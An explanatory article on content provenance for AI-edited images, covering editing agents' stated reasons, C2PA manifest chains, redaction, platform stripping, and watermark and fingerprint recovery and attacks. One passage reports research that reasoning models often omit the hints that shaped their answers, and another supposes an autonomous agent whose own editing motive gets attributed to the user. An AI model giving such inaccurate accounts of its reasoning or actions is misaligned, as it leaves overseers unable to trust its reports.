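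JarvisEvo beat Google's Nano-Banana image model by an average of 18.95% on measures of how well an edit preserves the original content. This result doesn't show whether an editing agent's rationale matches its edit, and published tests of that seem to be scarce.

*EditAgent* (2026) comes closer to such a test. A planner splits the request into ordered steps, and another component names the operation and target for each step. One or more editing methods then produce candidate images. A separate model judges the candidates using a verification record, which can include a close-up of the edited area or measurements of brightness, colour shift and clipping (lost detail in very light or dark areas). In one example, the close-up shows blurring left by the removal tool. The judge accepts a candidate or sends back feedback for another attempt. This process checks whether the edit achieved what the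 step required, which is more useful to a later checker than a fluent explanation. The judge can still make mistakes, and it has no access to the user's motive.

Some edits have no user's motive behind them. The agent in *PhotoAgent* (2026) can work without a command. It proposes edits, explores sequences of them, scores the results and keeps a history to guide its next choices. If it removed a passer-by to improve the composition, the stated purpose would be the agent's, and a record that attributed it to the user would be wrong.

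Research on language models gives another reason for caution. Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that when a hint influenced an answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A checker can compare an agent's explanation of an edit with the image, but cannot rely on the explanation to show what caused the edit.

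### Fields that require a log

Forensic examiners who brighten dark security footage or sharpen a blurred number plate have to justify their edits to people who may dispute them. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, a US body that writes guidance for examiners, tells them to preserve the original, work on a copy and document the processing so that another trained examiner could repeat it. An opposing expert can then apply the same steps to the original and compare the results. A stated purpose, such as making a number plate legible, explains why the examiner chose a particular filter, but it doesn't make the result more reliable if nobody else can reproduce it.

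Scientific journals give reasons even less weight. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, whose image rules many other journals have followed, lets authors adjust the brightness of a whole image as long as this doesn't hide or misrepresent information in the original. It doesn't let them remove or enhance a specific feature. An author who erased a distracting smudge from a microscope image would break this rule, however honest the reason. Editors can ask for the original data to see what the edit removed.

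The Office of Research Integrity, the US government's research-misconduct office, takes a similar view of Content Credentials. In *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance*, it warns that they can show that someone made an edit "but not why", and cannot distinguish a legitimate adjustment for clarity from a questionable manipulation. It recommends that expert reviewers use the edit history to judge whether the changes were scientifically appropriate, and does not ask researchers to give more reasons.

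The Office of Research Integrity also suggests being suspicious of research images that lack credentials, although a missing record means little for pictures in general. This could work for a journal, which can tell its authors in advance to supply credentials, but it would have to make exceptions for microscopes and other instruments that don't write them. The journal can also demand the original file and reject the paper if the author refuses. A stranger who finds the picture of the flooded street on social media can't require any of this from the person who posted it, and has no agreed rule about which edits are acceptable.

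### A true reason that hides a material change

Suppose the flooded street had started as a photograph, and the passer-by was the only clue that the water was ankle-deep. The editor removed the figure because it was distracting and honestly recorded that reason. A news site then publishes the edited picture under the headline "Streets under a metre of water", and readers can no longer tell from the picture that the headline is false.

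The reason fails here because it answers a question about the editor, while the reader's question is about the street. Let *x* be the picture before an edit, *x*′ the picture after it and *q* a question about the scene. The edit is material to *q* if a careful viewer would answer *q* differently after seeing *x*′ instead of *x*, or could no longer answer it at all. The editor's motive plays no part in this definition. The same removal, with the same honest reason, can be material to one question and irrelevant to another:

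| Question about the scene | Is the removal material? |
|---|---|
| Was the street flooded? | No, both versions show the water |
| What colour were the houses? | No, unless the figure stood in front of one |
| How deep was the water? | Yes, only the figure showed the depth |
| Was anyone still in the street? | Yes, the edited version looks empty |

An editor cannot foresee every question that someone will later ask about a picture, so even a conscientious one may record a harmless purpose for an edit that turns out to matter. An edit made with a bad motive can also be immaterial. For example, someone might brighten a photograph to make a rival's flood barrier look worse, but change it too little to affect anyone's judgement.

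### What a checker can test

A checker can test whether the reason, the operation and the region agree with one another. If the stated reason is "correct exposure" but the source type shows that an AI model generated new material, the entry contradicts itself. The same is true of "remove dust spot" when the marked rectangle is 180 pixels wide and 460 high. In the cropped picture of the flooded street, which measures 1,336 by 1,024 pixels, that rectangle covers about 6% of the frame:

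(180 × 460) / (1,336 × 1,024) ≈ 0.06

Software could run such comparisons and flag the entries that don't fit. If the record also includes the prompt, a checker can compare the declared purpose with what the user typed. A prompt asking for "deeper water" would be hard to reconcile with the declared purpose "remove distracting passer-by". A checker with the earlier version of the picture could see what the editor had removed.

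A stated reason that contradicts the recorded operation is strong evidence that something is wrong with the record, though the cause may be a software fault or a careless user. Agreement between the two is much weaker evidence that the record is accurate, because a dishonest editor can easily choose a reason that fits the operation. It is weaker still if a single AI agent wrote every field, since the agent could misdescribe the edit the same way in each one.

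Comparing a stated reason with the recorded edit and the image cannot establish the editor's motive. "Remove distracting passer-by" and "make the flood look deeper" could both fit the same operation, rectangle and pixels. Detectors designed to infer an edit's intent from the image face the same limit. Evidence of motive would have to come from elsewhere, such as the editor's messages or a pattern in their other edits.

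### The case for recording reasons

Reasons can still help some readers, and an honest editor loses little by giving them. A long edit record may contain dozens of entries named `edited`, and reasons can help a picture editor decide which to open first. "Remove sensor dust" and "obscure child's face at parents' request" call for different checks, even if both edits affected a small area. From the second reason, a reader can also learn that the newspaper hid the face deliberately and may still have an unobscured original that it could show to a court. The operation and region alone wouldn't reveal this.

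Stated reasons can draw attention away from an edit as easily as towards it. A reader who skips every edit labelled as cosmetic will miss the removal of the passer-by. Reasons are therefore more useful for deciding what to inspect first than for deciding what to ignore, and an AI edit that removes a person is worth inspecting however it is labelled.

Supporters can also argue that a false reason can be held against the editor, because signing it commits them to one account. Without a stated reason, the editor could offer any excuse later. If investigators find a message in which the editor asked for the flood to look worse, they can use the record to show that the editor gave readers a different reason.

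This argument is strongest inside an organisation that knows its staff. A newspaper can require a reason for every AI edit, match the entry to an employee's account and discipline an employee who lied. Under C2PA alone, the link to a person is weak because the software maker signs the record. The maker cannot know why a customer removed a passer-by from an image, and it does not have to vouch for the reason the customer typed.

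Even when the editor is named, a lie about motive is hard to prove. A statement about an edit's effect is easier to check, and harder to explain away if it is false. The editor of the flooded street image could write "removed a person standing in ankle-deep water", which anyone with the earlier version could confirm. Viewers without that version would also learn from the note that the picture had lost its only clue to the water's depth.

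## Keeping the history through later edits

A note about the removed passer-by helps readers only while it stays with the picture. A picture may pass through several programs before publication, and each can extend the record, shorten it or lose it. Under C2PA, a program that changes the picture keeps every earlier manifest and adds a new one for the new version. This works only if every program that changes the picture does this.

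### What happens when someone edits a signed image

When the image generator delivers the image of the flooded street, the file contains the picture and a manifest with a hash of the file's bytes. The hash leaves out the part of the file that holds the manifests, because adding a manifest would otherwise make the hash invalid. C2PA calls this hash a hard binding because it ties the manifest to exact bytes.

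If the user brightens the picture and exports it, the bytes change and the generator's hash no longer matches. The editing program can't correct the old hash, because it doesn't have the generator's key and couldn't sign the corrected manifest. Under C2PA's version 2.2 rules, it does the following instead:

1. It checks the generator's manifest against the picture as it was when the user opened it.
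2. It copies that manifest, unchanged, into the new file.
3. It writes an ingredient assertion, which identifies the earlier version and contains a hash of the old manifest and the results of the check.
4. It lists its own edits, starting with `opened`, and computes a hash of the exported picture.
5. It signs all of this as a new manifest and places it last, where checking tools look for the current one.

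Let *x*₁ be the generated picture, *x*₂ the exported one, *A*₁ and *A*₂ the two lists of actions, and *h* the hash function. In simplified form, the two manifests are:

*M*₁ = Sign(generator: *A*₁, *h*(*x*₁))

*M*₂ = Sign(editor: *A*₂, *h*(*x*₂), *h*(*M*₁))

If someone later altered *M*₁, a checking tool would detect the change because the hash of *M*₁ would no longer match the one inside *M*₂. But the tool can't recompute *h*(*x*₁) because the new file doesn't contain the original picture *x*₁.

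### Parents, components and inputs

An ingredient can have one of three relationships to the new image:

| Relationship | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `parentOf` | The new image is an edited or re-encoded version of this file | The generated street that the user opened |
| `componentOf` | This file is one of several parts of the new image | A road sign pasted into the street |
| `inputTo` | A process such as an AI model used this material | The prompt, the settings or the mask |

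Software must add an `opened` action for a parent and a `placed` action for a component. The flooded street has had no component so far. Suppose the user also pastes in a "road closed" sign from a photograph that a signing camera took, and a news website later signs a smaller copy of the result. The full graph looks like this:

```
prompt-1, settings-1
        |
     inputTo
        v
MANIFEST 1 (image generator)     MANIFEST C (camera)
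generated street                 photograph of a road sign
        |                                |
     parentOf                       componentOf
        |                                |
        +---------------+----------------+
                        v
             MANIFEST 2 (editing program)  <-- inputTo -- mask-2,
             exported picture                             settings-2
                        |
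                     parentOf
                        v
             MANIFEST 3 (news website)
             smaller copy
```

Each manifest refers back to its ingredients, so the links in the file run opposite to the arrows, which go from earlier material to later material. A manifest has to exist before another can include its hash, so the graph can't loop. For the same reason, the original generated file can't show what other people later made from it.

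The relationship that the editing program records for each source image affects how a checker interprets the picture. If the program had recorded the camera's photograph as the parent and the generated street as a component, the result would look like an edited photograph of a real place.

C2PA advises signing only at significant events, which keeps the graph small. Fewer manifests are also easier to validate, according to C2PA's implementation guidance. But a single manifest may then cover many edits in no guaranteed order. If the editing program had signed after the brightening, after the generative fill and after the crop, the chain of hashes would have fixed the order of the three versions. A newsroom could compromise by signing just before and just after any AI edit.

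Some changes affect only the record, such as adding a trusted time-stamp. For these, software should write an update manifest, which has no image hash. A checking tool follows the parent links back to the nearest manifest with an image hash. C2PA version 2.3 lets an update manifest list only opening, publishing, metadata edits and redaction, since any other action would imply a change to the picture.

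### How a checker works back through the graph

A checking tool that receives the website's copy starts with Manifest 3, where it verifies the signature, checks the assertions and compares the hash with the file. It then follows the ingredient links to Manifest 2 and from there to Manifest 1 and the camera's manifest. In each manifest, it notes any assertions that a later signer removed. C2PA calls this recursive validation, because the tool repeats the search for each ingredient's own ingredients.

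The tool can then validate each earlier manifest in two ways. The faster method is to recompute the hash of the whole manifest and compare it with the hash that the next program stored. If they match, the tool accepts the results that the next program recorded when it imported the file, which makes sense only if the tool trusts that program. The slower method is to verify the old signature, its time-stamp, its certificate status and each remaining assertion. The tool then reports any differences between its findings and the results recorded at import. It has to use the slower method if someone has redacted part of the manifest, because the redaction changes the manifest's hash.

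Neither method can confirm that an earlier manifest matched its picture. C2PA does not validate the image hashes of ingredients, because the tool checking the file has only the latest version. In the flooded street example, a valid Manifest 1 shows that the generator signed a picture that had a particular hash, but the evidence that the user opened that same picture is the editing program's report. Someone with the original file could recompute its hash, but anyone else would have to rely on the editing program or compare thumbnails by eye.

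### An edit in a program that ignores the standard

Suppose the user first opens the generated street in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials and uses AI to remove the passer-by. They then brighten and crop the result in the editing program that does support them, with no road sign this time. What a checker can learn depends on how the first program handled the generator's manifest.

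If that program dropped the manifest when it saved the picture, the final file has a single manifest, with actions like these:

```
MANIFEST (editing program)
{
  "actions": [
    { "action": "c2pa.opened",
      "parameters": { "ingredients": ["image-1"] } },
    { "action": "c2pa.adjustedColor",
      "digitalSourceType": "humanEdits" },
    { "action": "c2pa.cropped" }
  ],
  "allActionsIncluded": true
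}
image-1: { "relationship": "parentOf" }   (no earlier manifest)
```

Every entry is true and the signature is valid, but the record no longer shows either use of AI, so it no longer contradicts the caption "our street this morning". A checking tool should return the code `ingredient.unknownProvenance`, which C2PA classes as information, not a failure. A careful checker could therefore see that the history starts partway through, but not that anything suspicious happened before then. A thumbnail of the parent wouldn't help, because the editing program would make it from the file it opened, which no longer showed the passer-by.

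The unsupported program might instead leave the old manifest in the file. The editing program would then find that the hash didn't match. If it keeps the manifest, C2PA requires it to record the failure but lets the user continue. Under C2PA, that record counts as an explicit statement that someone acknowledged the problem and went ahead. Anyone who checked the picture later would learn that a model generated it and that the file changed before the editing program opened it. The mismatch alone wouldn't show what had changed, although a thumbnail in the generator's manifest might still show the passer-by. The damaged history would be more useful than none, but the user can also tell the editing program to leave it out.

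An organisation can disclose such a gap. In C2PA's guidance, a fictional broadcaster runs a video through older equipment that loses the manifest, then uses a watermark to recover it. The broadcaster adds the recovered manifest as an ingredient and records that the history was disconnected for a time. C2PA regards the broadcaster's control of the video during the gap as a trust signal, but it can only reassure viewers who trust the broadcaster.

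Small losses also add up. If five programs handle a picture in turn and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping the record, the chance that it survives all five is about 59%:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The 90% is an invented figure, but the calculation shows why a long workflow needs almost every program to preserve the record.

### Conversions and products from the same company

Changing the file format can remove a record even if the picture looks identical. Older formats such as BMP can't hold an embedded manifest, so the software has to store the manifest elsewhere. If someone converted the flooded street image to BMP and back to JPEG without storing the manifest separately, the new JPEG would have no history.

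Products from a company that supports the standard also need extra steps to preserve the record. Adobe's *C2PA metadata in AI Assistant* describes the image tools in Journey Optimizer, the company's marketing software. Cropping an image there recreates its pixels, which would normally erase the record, so the assistant reads the record before the crop, then rebuilds it and attaches it to the result. It does the same when a user adds text over an image. When a user combines several images, the assistant merges their records into one that lists every source with a generative AI action.

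This process preserves the fact that AI was involved well. It may be less useful for reconstructing the rest of the history, since Adobe says that a crop adds no new AI action but doesn't say whether the crop gets its own entry. It is also unclear whether an ordinary photograph with a camera's signed record would keep that record after a crop. The general rule is that a crop preserves any existing record, but in one example Adobe says that a cropped stock photograph gets no record because it has no generative AI action.

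The record stays with an image that a user downloads or exports from Journey Optimizer. It may be lost if the image is imported from a PDF or as base64, which encodes a file's bytes as text. The assistant then finds no record and creates none for the result. A user who moved the flooded street image into an email campaign this way could lose its AI history without leaving the company's software.

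### The cost of a long history

Keeping every old manifest makes the file larger. Some formats, including JPEG, require a program to reserve space for the signature before it knows how large the signature will be. C2PA recommends starting with 25 kilobytes of padding, and the program keeps the reserved space at the same size after signing. If all four signers in the graph did this, the reserved space alone would take up about 100 kilobytes:

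4 × 25 = 100

Thumbnails, prompts and reference images add more data, and later files inherit them. The total could exceed the size of a small web picture. Software can compress whole manifests, which should shrink padding especially well because it is all zeros. Software can also store the manifests on a server and leave a link in the file, but the history then depends on the server staying available. If a program can't fetch an ingredient's remote manifest, C2PA recommends that it record the manifest as inaccessible.

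Old steps can also contain private data. A home address in the prompt for the flooded street would pass from the generator's manifest into the editor's file and then into the website's copy. The same kind of thumbnail of an earlier version that shows a checker the missing passer-by could also expose a child's face that a newspaper had blurred. Software can deal with this mainly by pruning the history or redacting parts of it.

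### Pruning and summarising

Pruning omits one or more earlier manifests entirely. Version 2.2 requires software to copy the manifests it has validated unless a user or a setting overrides this. C2PA's July 2026 white paper also describes software that summarises a branch of the graph by dropping the old manifest and adding a source type to the ingredient assertion, such as `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` for a generated image.

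The label preserves the most important fact about the flooded street image, but after pruning, a checker can no longer verify the image generator's own signature. The only evidence left is a statement in the editing program's manifest. The prompt, the settings and the generator's time-stamp are also lost unless the editing program copied them.

The label is optional, but leaving it out could badly mislead readers. The editing program's own actions include a human colour adjustment and an AI edit with the source type `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`. Without the generator's manifest or a label in its place, the record would look like that of a real street photo with one area repainted. A program that prunes an AI-generated ingredient should therefore always add the label.

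A publisher might go further and replace the whole history. C2PA generally advises against this because it completely changes the image's provenance, but accepts that a publisher may want to remove all details of capture and editing and leave only its own publishing information. This could protect a photographer in danger, but readers would have to trust the publisher because they would have nothing to check its information against.

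### What redaction removes and leaves behind

Redaction is more selective than pruning because it removes single assertions. The later signer either deletes an assertion or overwrites its contents with zeros, and must list it in the new manifest. The list includes the assertion's label, so a checker can tell that someone removed, for example, a thumbnail or metadata, but not what it contained. A signer can't redact an assertion in its own manifest.

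Some assertions combine private and useful information. If one contains both a photograph's location and the camera model, a later signer can redact the whole assertion and add a new one with only the camera model. C2PA says viewing software should associate the new assertion with the later signer, since the original signer never signed that version.

C2PA forbids the redaction of two kinds of assertion: the hash of the image, which a checker needs to test the image's integrity, and the list of actions, which C2PA considers essential to understanding the history. A signer therefore can't use redaction to hide the entry for the passer-by while keeping the rest of Manifest 2. A drawback is that the free-text description of an edit is part of the same list, so it can't be redacted either. If an editor typed "removed my neighbour Anna", a later signer could remove the name only by pruning the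 whole manifest.

The ban on redacting actions also has a gap. C2PA lets a signer redact an ingredient assertion and then requires the removal of the manifest that the assertion refers to, unless something else still refers to that manifest. The news website could redact the assertion in Manifest 2 that identifies the generated street. This would remove Manifest 1, including the `created` entry that nobody may redact directly. The removal would leave traces, because the website must list the redacted assertion and the editing program's `opened` action would remain. It might also cause validation to fail, because C2PA generally requires every `opened` action to link to a parent that the tool can find.

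Redaction can also make legitimate records fail validation. If an ingredient link uses either of the two older versions of the format, a later redaction makes that ingredient fail validation. Only the third version, which C2PA introduced in September 2024, supports the slower check that redacted manifests need. A person who removes their address from an old file could end up with a record that looks tampered with.

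Removing data from one file doesn't remove it from copies that other people already have. C2PA also warns that a search by watermark or fingerprint may lead from the redacted picture back to an earlier manifest that still contains the data.

### Resized and re-encoded copies

Websites routinely make smaller or more compressed copies of uploaded pictures. C2PA calls such a copy a rendition if the changes are non-editorial. A website that supports the standard can record a rendition by opening the uploaded picture as the parent, making the copy and signing a new manifest, as in Manifest 3 above.

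Under C2PA's rule, a list of actions counts as an assertion of no editorial change only if every action in it is `published`, `transcoded` or `repackaged`. A single parent is a further sign that the copy came directly from that picture. `transcoded` covers changes of format, bitrate and resolution, while `repackaged` means moving the same encoded content into a different type of file. If the website recorded a change of resolution as `resized` instead of `transcoded`, its list would no longer meet the rule. A preview that cuts off the edges of the picture shouldn't meet it either, because the website would have to record a crop.

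Read literally, the rule also conflicts with the requirement that an edited file's list start with `opened`, which isn't one of the three permitted names. A practical checking tool would have to ignore that entry or look for the three names in a separate list.

The assertion is the website's word, and a checking tool doesn't compare the two pictures to test it. Even an accurate assertion doesn't guarantee that the copy shows everything the original did. If the passer-by were still in the flooded street, they would be 460 pixels tall in the original, which is 1,536 pixels wide. In a preview 120 pixels wide, they would be about 36 pixels tall:

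460 × 120 / 1,536 ≈ 36

At that size, a viewer might not be able to tell whether the water reached the person's ankles or shins. The website would have made no editorial change as C2PA defines it, but a reader who saw only the preview could still misjudge the flood's depth. With an intact record, the reader would at least know that a larger version existed.

Many copies lack such a record because, as C2PA notes, social media platforms that don't support the standard often change a picture's resolution or quality without adding a manifest.

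## Finding the record again after it has been stripped

Recent tests suggest that an image or video posted on a large social network usually loses its Content Credentials. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test, run on 21 September 2026. The researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Six of the tools attached Content Credentials. The researchers made 59 uploads to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded copies where the sites allowed it.

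Most of the original signals were gone. Those that remained were mainly ones that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read, including SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. TikTok also seemed to write its own AI label into the downloaded files as Content Credentials, so a checker might find a valid record with no history from before the upload. The researchers don't count the losses file by file, so their test doesn't give an exact stripping rate.

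In an earlier, smaller test, the Washington Post posted one video from OpenAI's Sora app to eight platforms with the default settings (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the Content Credentials, although several of the companies belong to C2PA. California will require large platforms to keep such data from January 2027, where technically feasible, so a later test may give different results.

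Ordinary software can also strip the record. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) reports a test of FFmpeg, a free program for converting video, on files from four AI companies. The test used six kinds of repackaging or re-encoding, with at most three files for each combination of company and conversion. Every conversion removed the manifest. The files' Chinese AI-labelling tags also disappeared by default but survived when the testers told the program to copy them, so some losses come from default settings rather than a technical obstacle.

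Counts for messaging apps and screenshots are harder to find. A screenshot loses the record because the device makes a new file from the pixels on the screen, so C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) advises people to work from the original exported file.

Few images on the web have a record. The IPTC's Metawatch project collects images from websites, many of them news sites, and checks their metadata. By July 2026, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a manifest, according to the IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. Four of the 15 came from the IPTC's own site. One of the 15 no longer matched its hash, which the IPTC says typically happens when a delivery server re-encodes a picture. The survey can't distinguish images that lost a record from those that never had one. Meta, for example, did not seem to add Content Credentials to images from its meta.ai service, according to Indicator's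 audit of AI labels, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against the complete removal of manifests. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that distrusting any image without a record would work only if real images had records too and websites everywhere preserved them. In the IPTC's sample, this rule would treat 6,830 of 6,845 images as suspect.

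### From a watermark to a manifest

C2PA's alternative is to keep a second copy of the manifest on a server. Software can then find that copy through a soft binding, which is a watermark in the picture or a fingerprint of its appearance. Recovery works in five steps:

1. The signing software adds a watermark that contains an identifier, or computes a fingerprint. It lists this soft binding in the manifest and stores a copy of the manifest online.
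2. A checker who has a stripped copy of the picture reads the watermark or recomputes the fingerprint.
3. The checker sends the result to a lookup service. In C2PA's standard interface, the service returns the identifiers of zero or more matching manifests.
4. The checker downloads the manifest and verifies its signature.
5. The checker compares the image hash in the manifest with the hash of the stripped copy.

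Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes such a service for pictures that contain TrustMark, Adobe's open-source watermark. In *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials*, the Content Authenticity Initiative recommends using an attached manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together, so that each can make up for a weakness in the others.

A watermark can only point to an edit history because it is far too small to contain one. A watermark of 256 bits holds 32 bytes:

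256 / 8 = 32

The watermark can hold 32 characters of plain English. The reason "remove distracting passer-by" would fit, at 28 characters. The fuller record of the flooded street describes the same edit as "Passer-by replaced with generated background", which has 44 characters and wouldn't fit. C2PA recommends reserving 25 kilobytes for a signature, about 780 times the watermark's capacity.

But 256 bits is more than enough for an identifier. It allows about 10⁷⁷ different values, so a company could give every image its own number with a much shorter watermark. Adding a new watermark after each edit doesn't get around the size limit, because Young and colleagues warn that detection errors increase as software adds more watermarks to the same picture.

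### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could conclude from all three methods together. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a company generates and signs the image on secure servers, adds a watermark, computes a fingerprint and keeps databases that link both to the stored manifest.

The check of the attached manifest has three possible results: the manifest is missing, its hash matches, or its hash doesn't match. The watermark check has five. The tool may be unavailable or find no watermark. If it finds one, the watermark may lead to a manifest with a matching hash, a manifest with a hash that doesn't match, or no stored manifest. The fingerprint check has the same five.

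Multiplying these gives 75 combinations, but Young and colleagues list 60. They leave out some that make no sense, such as an attached manifest with a matching hash and a watermark that leads to a manifest with the wrong one. Counting the rows of their list by confidence level gives this table:

| Attached manifest | High | Low | Lowest | No conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present, hash matches | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
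| Present, hash doesn't match | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 22 |
| Missing | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 22 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 18 | 12 | 60 |

In 16 of the 20 high-confidence combinations, the attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file, so the watermark and fingerprint add nothing. In the other four, the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. Two of those involve a file with the wrong manifest attached, which suggests that someone replaced the original. The watermark can therefore help detect a replaced manifest as well as recover a missing one.

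The combinations aren't equally likely, so these numbers don't mean that recovery works a third of the time. Young and colleagues expect most files to give no usable result until more software supports C2PA. They also expect sophisticated attackers, such as states, to be able to defeat all three methods.

In eight combinations, the fingerprint leads to a manifest whose hash matches the file, but Young and colleagues still call the result only a "possible match" and want a person to review it. This seems stricter than necessary, because a matching hash on a validly signed manifest is equally strong evidence whether a watermark or a fingerprint led to it. Some of the eight do contain a contradiction, since an exact copy of the picture should still have a readable watermark. But the low rating is harder to justify when the watermark tool was unavailable.

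The requirement for an exact hash also limits what the watermark can achieve. If a website removes only the manifest, the hash can still match because the rest of the file is unchanged, but it fails if the website also shrinks or recompresses the picture. Platforms often do both, so a recovered record will probably fall short of high confidence when people most need it.

### What the recovered record describes

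After an edit, a recovered record may describe an earlier version of the picture. Call the generated street *x*₁, the edited export *x*₂ and the smaller copy on a website *x*₃. Suppose the image generator added a watermark but the editing program did not, and the website removed all the manifests. The watermark in *x*₃ then leads to the generator's manifest *M*₁, which contains the hash of *x*₁:

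lookup(*x*₃) = *M*₁, but *h*(*x*₃) ≠ *h*(*x*₁)

This result is low-confidence but still useful. *M*₁ identifies the picture as AI-generated, but it has no entry for the later removal of the passer-by, who would still appear in any thumbnail it contains.

If the editing program had added its own watermark and stored its manifest, the checker could recover the complete list of edits. The hash still wouldn't match, because the website's copy is smaller than the export, and the mismatch wouldn't show whether anything else had changed. Young and colleagues note that a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint, so a matching fingerprint wouldn't rule out other changes.

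A recovered record can be misleading if the original was a photograph. Suppose a camera's manifest and watermark identify a picture of a real flood, and someone removes a passer-by with a program that ignores both. The lookup returns the genuine record of the original photograph. Someone who read the record but missed that its hash doesn't match the altered picture would trust that picture more than if the lookup had found nothing.

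For this reason, Young and colleagues suggest that public checking tools might show only high-confidence results and that companies give the rest to forensic investigators. This would prevent many false assurances, but it would also hide the generator's record from a stranger looking at the flooded street. A tool could instead show the recovered record as the history of an earlier version, with the thumbnail next to the current picture. Young and colleagues allow for showing weaker results if the tool clearly distinguishes them.

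### What a watermark survives

A robust watermark consists of many small changes to the pixels, usually spread across the picture. This helps it survive compression, which discards fine detail, and cropping, which removes only part of the frame. Google's and OpenAI's watermarks survived the platforms' processing in the September 2026 test. The Content Authenticity Initiative says that TrustMark can also withstand platform processing that removes metadata, although this is Adobe's own account of its product. Young and colleagues say that robust watermarking methods are lacking for images made only of pure black and white pixels.

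The edits to the flooded street would leave most of the marked area in place. The crop removes 200 of 1,536 columns, and the generative fill repaints a rectangle 180 pixels wide and 460 high. If the program left everything outside the rectangle alone, about 82% of the original picture's area would remain:

(1,336 × 1,024 − 180 × 460) / (1,536 × 1,024) ≈ 0.82

The brightening affects all the remaining pixels, but a robust watermark should withstand a moderate change. That robustness also means the watermark can't reveal whether the passer-by was removed, because it stays readable either way.

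Generative models pose a much greater threat when they redraw the whole picture. A diffusion model may add noise and then build a clean image with the same visible content. Nothing in this process requires the new image to keep a faint pattern that viewers can't see, so the watermark may disappear even if nobody meant to remove it. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) therefore recommends treating such editing as a "stress test" for watermarks and fingerprints, and says that users of provenance systems should be told how those systems can fail.

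Regenerating an image can remove far more watermarks than ordinary distortion does. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Zhao and colleagues reported that regeneration removed 93–99% of the marks from RivaGAN, a watermarking method known for its resilience, while the simpler attacks they compared it with removed no more than 3%. These figures are several years old and cover one method, so they don't give a failure rate for SynthID or TrustMark.

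Deliberate removal has also worked against other methods. The winners of a 2024 watermark-removal contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reported removing 95.7% of the marks with little loss of picture quality, according to Young and colleagues. A contest gives attackers time and a clear target. Most people who repost a picture aren't trying to erase anything, but someone who wants to pass off a generated image of a flood as real has a good reason to try.

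An image's edit record can continue after the image is regenerated if the AI company cooperates. The company's software can detect the old watermark, add a new one to the new image and store a manifest that links the two versions. A model run on someone's own computer may do none of this.

### Copied watermarks

An attacker may instead copy a genuine watermark onto another picture. Young and colleagues consider this difficult but possible, especially with the help of machine learning. The detector then reads a valid identifier that belongs to a different image. If the identifier came from a news agency's flood photograph, the lookup would return the agency's signed manifest, and everything in it would be true of the original photograph.

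The hash comparison prevents this from becoming a high-confidence match because the two files have different bytes. But a copy of the agency's photograph that had only been resized would also fail. The Content Authenticity Initiative addresses this by putting a fingerprint of the original inside the signed manifest. The fingerprint should match a resized copy but not an unrelated picture.

This makes simple copying much less useful, but only if the fingerprint is hard to fool. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* cites security research on content made to match a genuine file's soft binding, so that it appears to inherit that file's history.

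### False fingerprint matches

Unlike watermarks, fingerprints don't require any change to the picture, so there is no mark to remove. But different pictures can have the same or nearly the same fingerprint. Such a false match, called a collision, becomes more likely as the database grows.

Suppose a fingerprint divides a picture into 64 areas and stores one bit for each, depending on whether the area is light or dark. To allow for compression and resizing, a lookup service accepts any stored code that differs in up to eight bits. The chance that one random code falls within this limit is:

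*p* = [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, 8)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* bits differ. In a database of *N* = 1 billion images, the expected number of false matches per search is:

*N* × *p* ≈ 0.28

Roughly one search in four would therefore return at least one wrong image. These numbers are invented, and real pictures would probably produce more false matches than random codes because many look alike. Photos of flooded streets, for example, often show a pale sky above dark water.

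Allowing eight bits to differ can also miss an important edit. The rectangle where the passer-by stood covers about 6% of the cropped picture, or roughly four of the 64 parts, so the versions with and without the passer-by could easily count as a match. Such a match helps find the earlier version, but it can't show that nobody changed the picture.

Longer fingerprints reduce accidental collisions but require more computation and storage. Young and colleagues also recommend human review, which works better if the database keeps a thumbnail of each image. A 64-bit fingerprint takes up 8 bytes, so adding a 20-kilobyte thumbnail for each image would make the database about 2,500 times larger.

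Deliberate collisions are harder to prevent. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could make different pictures have matching image embeddings, which are fingerprints that a neural network computes from what a picture shows. The attacks worked even on the best models. Models that performed better at their normal tasks tended to resist them slightly more, so future models may offer better protection.

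### A watermark that anyone can check

Ideally, anyone could read the watermark, nobody without the secret key could forge it, and ordinary processing wouldn't destroy it. Fairoze and colleagues found that no existing system had all three properties. C2PA signatures are public and hard to forge but easy to lose. Robust watermarks last longer, but companies usually keep the method secret because an attacker who understood it could remove or imitate the mark.

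Their first attempt was a simple watermark that anyone can check. Each colour value in a pixel is a number from 0 to 255. The method signs the picture with the last binary digit of each number left out, then hides the signature in those digits. No value changes by more than 1, so viewers can't see the difference. Nobody can forge the signature without the key, but recompressing the picture would normally scramble the last digits, destroying the signature.

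They then designed a sturdier version that combines a robust watermark with an embedding. The signer computes an embedding *e* of the picture *x*, signs it with a secret key *sk* and hides both in the watermark:

*e* = Embed(*x*), σ = Sign(*sk*, *e*)

Someone who receives a changed copy *x*′ reads *e* and σ from the watermark, then makes two checks with the signer's public key *pk*:

Verify(*pk*, *e*, σ) and Compare(*e*, Embed(*x*′))

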